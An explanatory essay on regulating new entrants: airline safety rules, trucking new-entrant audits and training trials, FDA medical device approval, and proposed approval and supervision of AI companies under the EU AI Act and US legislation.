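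Evans suggested that new airlines had a low accident rate in the 1980s because regulators paid closer attention to them. Evans did not measure that attention, so the suggestion is only weak evidence that extra supervision makes new firms safer.

### The 1978 rules for commuter airlines

A regulator can also raise the standard for a whole type of firm, which covers entrants without singling them out. In 1978, the FAA required commuter airlines to have better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for their flights. Rose reports that passenger deaths per million boardings on these airlines fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the decline was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error or bad weather, which the new rules could plausibly have prevented.

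However, established jet airlines, which the commuter rules did not cover, improved about as much. Their accidents per departure fell by 54% between the same two periods, and accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. The chance of dying on a domestic jet flight fell by about two thirds between 1971–78 and 1979–86. If whatever made jets safer also helped commuter airlines, their death rate could have halved without any new rules.

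The mix of commuter airlines may have changed as well. After deregulation, large commuter airlines took over many routes that jet airlines had left. The 20 largest had 0.67 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 1.27 for commuter airlines overall, so the average death rate would have fallen as large commuter airlines carried a bigger share of passengers.

Some evidence still suggests the rules helped. From 1970 to 1980, a group of commuter airlines in the Allegheny system had a safety record as good as the jet airlines', while the commuter industry as a whole did much worse. Rose doubts that easier routes and better equipment fully explain this. If good practices made such a difference at Allegheny, requiring them elsewhere probably prevented some deaths, but we can't work out how many from these figures.

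### Trucking firms start first

A new US trucking firm can start hauling freight before anyone audits its safety. The audit comes at some point in the first 18 months, according to FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling*. An owner who doesn't know that the firm needs a drug and alcohol testing programme could therefore operate for months without one, even though a firm without one automatically fails the audit.

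Trucking has far too many entrants for airline-style checks. The federal comparison of crash rates alone covered over 174,000 of them. Checking them all at $150,000 each, the high end of what the government spent per airline application, would have cost about $26 billion.

An exam would be much cheaper. In 1999, Congress told the transport department to consider one for new firms, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA advances New Entrant proficiency exams rulemaking*. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, first asked for public comment a decade later, after a safety group petitioned for an exam (FMCSA, 2009). Congress made the exam compulsory in 2012, but the agency still had not introduced it in 2026. Its latest plan was to request comments again that November, which would not itself require anything of trucking firms.

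A new firm has no driving logs or repair records to audit until it starts work, which some defenders of the current system give as the reason for auditing later. An exam before then could still test whether the owner knows the rules. A stronger objection to an exam is that owners might memorise the answers without changing how they run the business. It could also burden people starting out with a single truck. Whether an exam would be worthwhile depends largely on whether teaching owners the rules prevents crashes.

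### The Montana training trials

FMCSA sponsored two training trials, the first in Montana in 2005–06. Each owner or manager got half a day of instruction and suggested homework to prepare the records an auditor would want to see. Firms that did the homework got feedback in a mock audit. The second trial, in 2010–12, was a group course that added lessons on safety culture and staying in business.

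| | 2005–06 | 2010–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained firms in the analysis | 221 | 170 |
| Untrained comparison firms | 6,434 | 11,561 |
| Crashes per driver, trained firms that did the homework | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Crashes per driver, trained firms that did not | 0.065 | Left out |
| Crashes per driver, comparison firms | 0.112 | 0.085 |

The trained firms had over 40% fewer crashes per driver than the comparison firms in 2005–06, and 21% fewer in 2010–12. Stowe gives the later difference as "nearly 30%," which comes from dividing the gap by the trained firms' rate instead of the comparison firms' rate. The 2010–12 difference was only borderline statistically significant.

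The main weakness of both trials is that careful owners may have been more likely to volunteer. FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015) reports that in the later trial the share of owners who agreed to attend fell from 59% to 8% after regulators relaxed the audit and owners stopped worrying about it. The analysis then left out 39 firms that did not complete the mock audit and another 34 that did. The remaining 170 were probably keener on safety than the average new firm.

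The 2005–06 results give another reason for doubt. Firms that skipped the homework had almost as few crashes as firms that did it, yet they did no better than the comparison firms in roadside inspections. If they had learned to follow the rules, their inspection results should probably have improved too. Their drivers may have been safer from the start, or crashes may have been easier to avoid in Montana than in the comparison firms' home states. The trial's director suspected that some of them were using back roads to avoid inspectors.

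The researchers counted drivers from safety reports, which may also have affected the crash rates. A firm whose trucks were inspected more often could appear to have more drivers, and therefore fewer crashes per driver. Firms that did the homework averaged 9.7 inspections, compared with 7.4 for the comparison firms. But this can't explain the low crash rate among firms that skipped the homework, because they averaged only 6.4.

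The 2015 evaluation was not fully independent either, because SAGE Corporation carried it out and, according to FMCSA, had delivered the 2005–06 training as a contractor.

Training had a much larger apparent effect on audit results. In 2011, 5.6% of trained firms failed their audits, compared with 39.2% of comparison firms. But trained firms had practised for the audit, and by 2013 the comparison firms' failure rate had fallen to 17.1% without any training. The change in audit standards probably explains much of that fall, so audit results are a poor measure of safety.

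FMCSA concludes that training will have to be compulsory to reach the owners who would refuse it. Those owners may have the most to learn, or they may attend the course and ignore it. The agency could find out by making the course compulsory for a randomly chosen group of new firms and comparing their crashes with those of the other new firms.

### Whether approval protects incumbents

The usual objection to certification is that incumbents already have their approvals, so any new requirement mainly keeps out their competitors. There is some support for this in medical devices, where Rogers found that many more new firms entered after the FDA moved device types into less demanding classes.

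But the first firm to sell a type of device often waits longer for approval than later entrants. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the FDA took 34% longer, or 7.2 months, to approve a pioneer's high-risk device than the next firm's. The pioneer has to work out what evidence the FDA wants, which benefits its first competitor. For drugs, where the requirements are better established, earlier research found a slight advantage for pioneers.

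In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, an earlier version of the study, Stern (2014) looked for the cause of the delay. Whether companies knew what to put in their applications seemed to matter more than whether the technology was new. The first device in a new FDA category took longer even if the agency already understood how it worked. After the FDA published guidelines for nine kinds of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The agency may have been getting faster at handling those devices anyway, but the size of the drop suggests that clear instructions helped.

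Without such instructions, small firms can get into serious trouble. One company expected approval in 2002 for a device to treat enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. This is consistent with uncertainty deterring such firms, although they might also avoid untested markets for other reasons.

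A long wait can make an entrant less careful afterwards. If a start-up has $30 million and spends $2 million a month, a six-month wait leaves it with $18 million to lose in an accident. It would skip a safeguard that is worth buying only for firms with at least $20 million at stake. If clear guidelines cut the wait by 40%, the start-up would have almost $23 million left and would still buy the safeguard.

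Faster approval also has risks. The FDA clears most medical devices because they are similar to "predicates," devices already on sale. Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied more than 35,000 such clearances from 2003 to 2018. According to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, devices based on three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled. Devices based on newer predicates also had more recalls.

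The obvious explanation is that a copy can inherit the faults of the original device, called the predicate. Some kinds of device may also be harder to make safely, which would lead to recalls of both the original and the copy. Either way, the FDA could use the fact that a predicate is under recall, but manufacturers don't have to disclose it.

The costs of approval therefore have to be weighed against what buyers learn from the tests. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, modeled both to compare US and European rules for medical devices. They could not distinguish the US testing requirement from the level that was best for buyers and sellers together, and they estimated that Europe would benefit from more testing. They also found that monitoring devices after approval could bring further gains. The extra US testing thus seems to have been worth the delay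 to entrants, at least for the devices they studied.

### Approval and supervision of AI companies

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. Its duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. An incumbent's older models therefore get up to two more years to comply than an entrant's new one.

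The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must show that these systems meet the requirements before selling them, though most can do the assessment themselves. The original deadline for most of these uses was August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Stern's results suggest that this is a good reason to wait, because complying with unspecified requirements would hurt small firms most.

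In the United States, developers have mostly let the government test models before release under voluntary agreements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A shared requirement like this would reduce the advantage of skipping tests, but it would have less effect on a foreign rival that releases open-weight models.

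The effect of a safety standard also depends on which companies have to meet it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a company that develops general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all.

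For example, suppose that without regulation the developer does 6 units of safety work and the specialist does 4, for a total of 10. The developer would like to do only 3, but the total would then drop to 7 and the product would lose too many customers. A new rule then requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The developer can now cut its work to 3 because the specialist has to do the other 6. The product ends up less safe than before, and the specialist, which may well be a small entrant, pays for more of the work. Laufer and colleagues find that a stronger standard for both companies can avoid this and leave both better off.

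Checking the company itself could also be useful. Even a basic review of Uber's self-driving division would have shown that it had no safety department. Such a review is much cheaper than testing every version of a product, which matters for AI because companies update their software often.

Supervision after release would have to be much faster than it was for airlines, because the FAA failed to keep up with ValuJet's growth and a chatbot can spread more quickly than an airline. A regulator could require a new check whenever a product reached a certain number of users or gained a risky new ability, whatever the company's age. Such a rule would have applied to Waymo when it expanded onto freeways.
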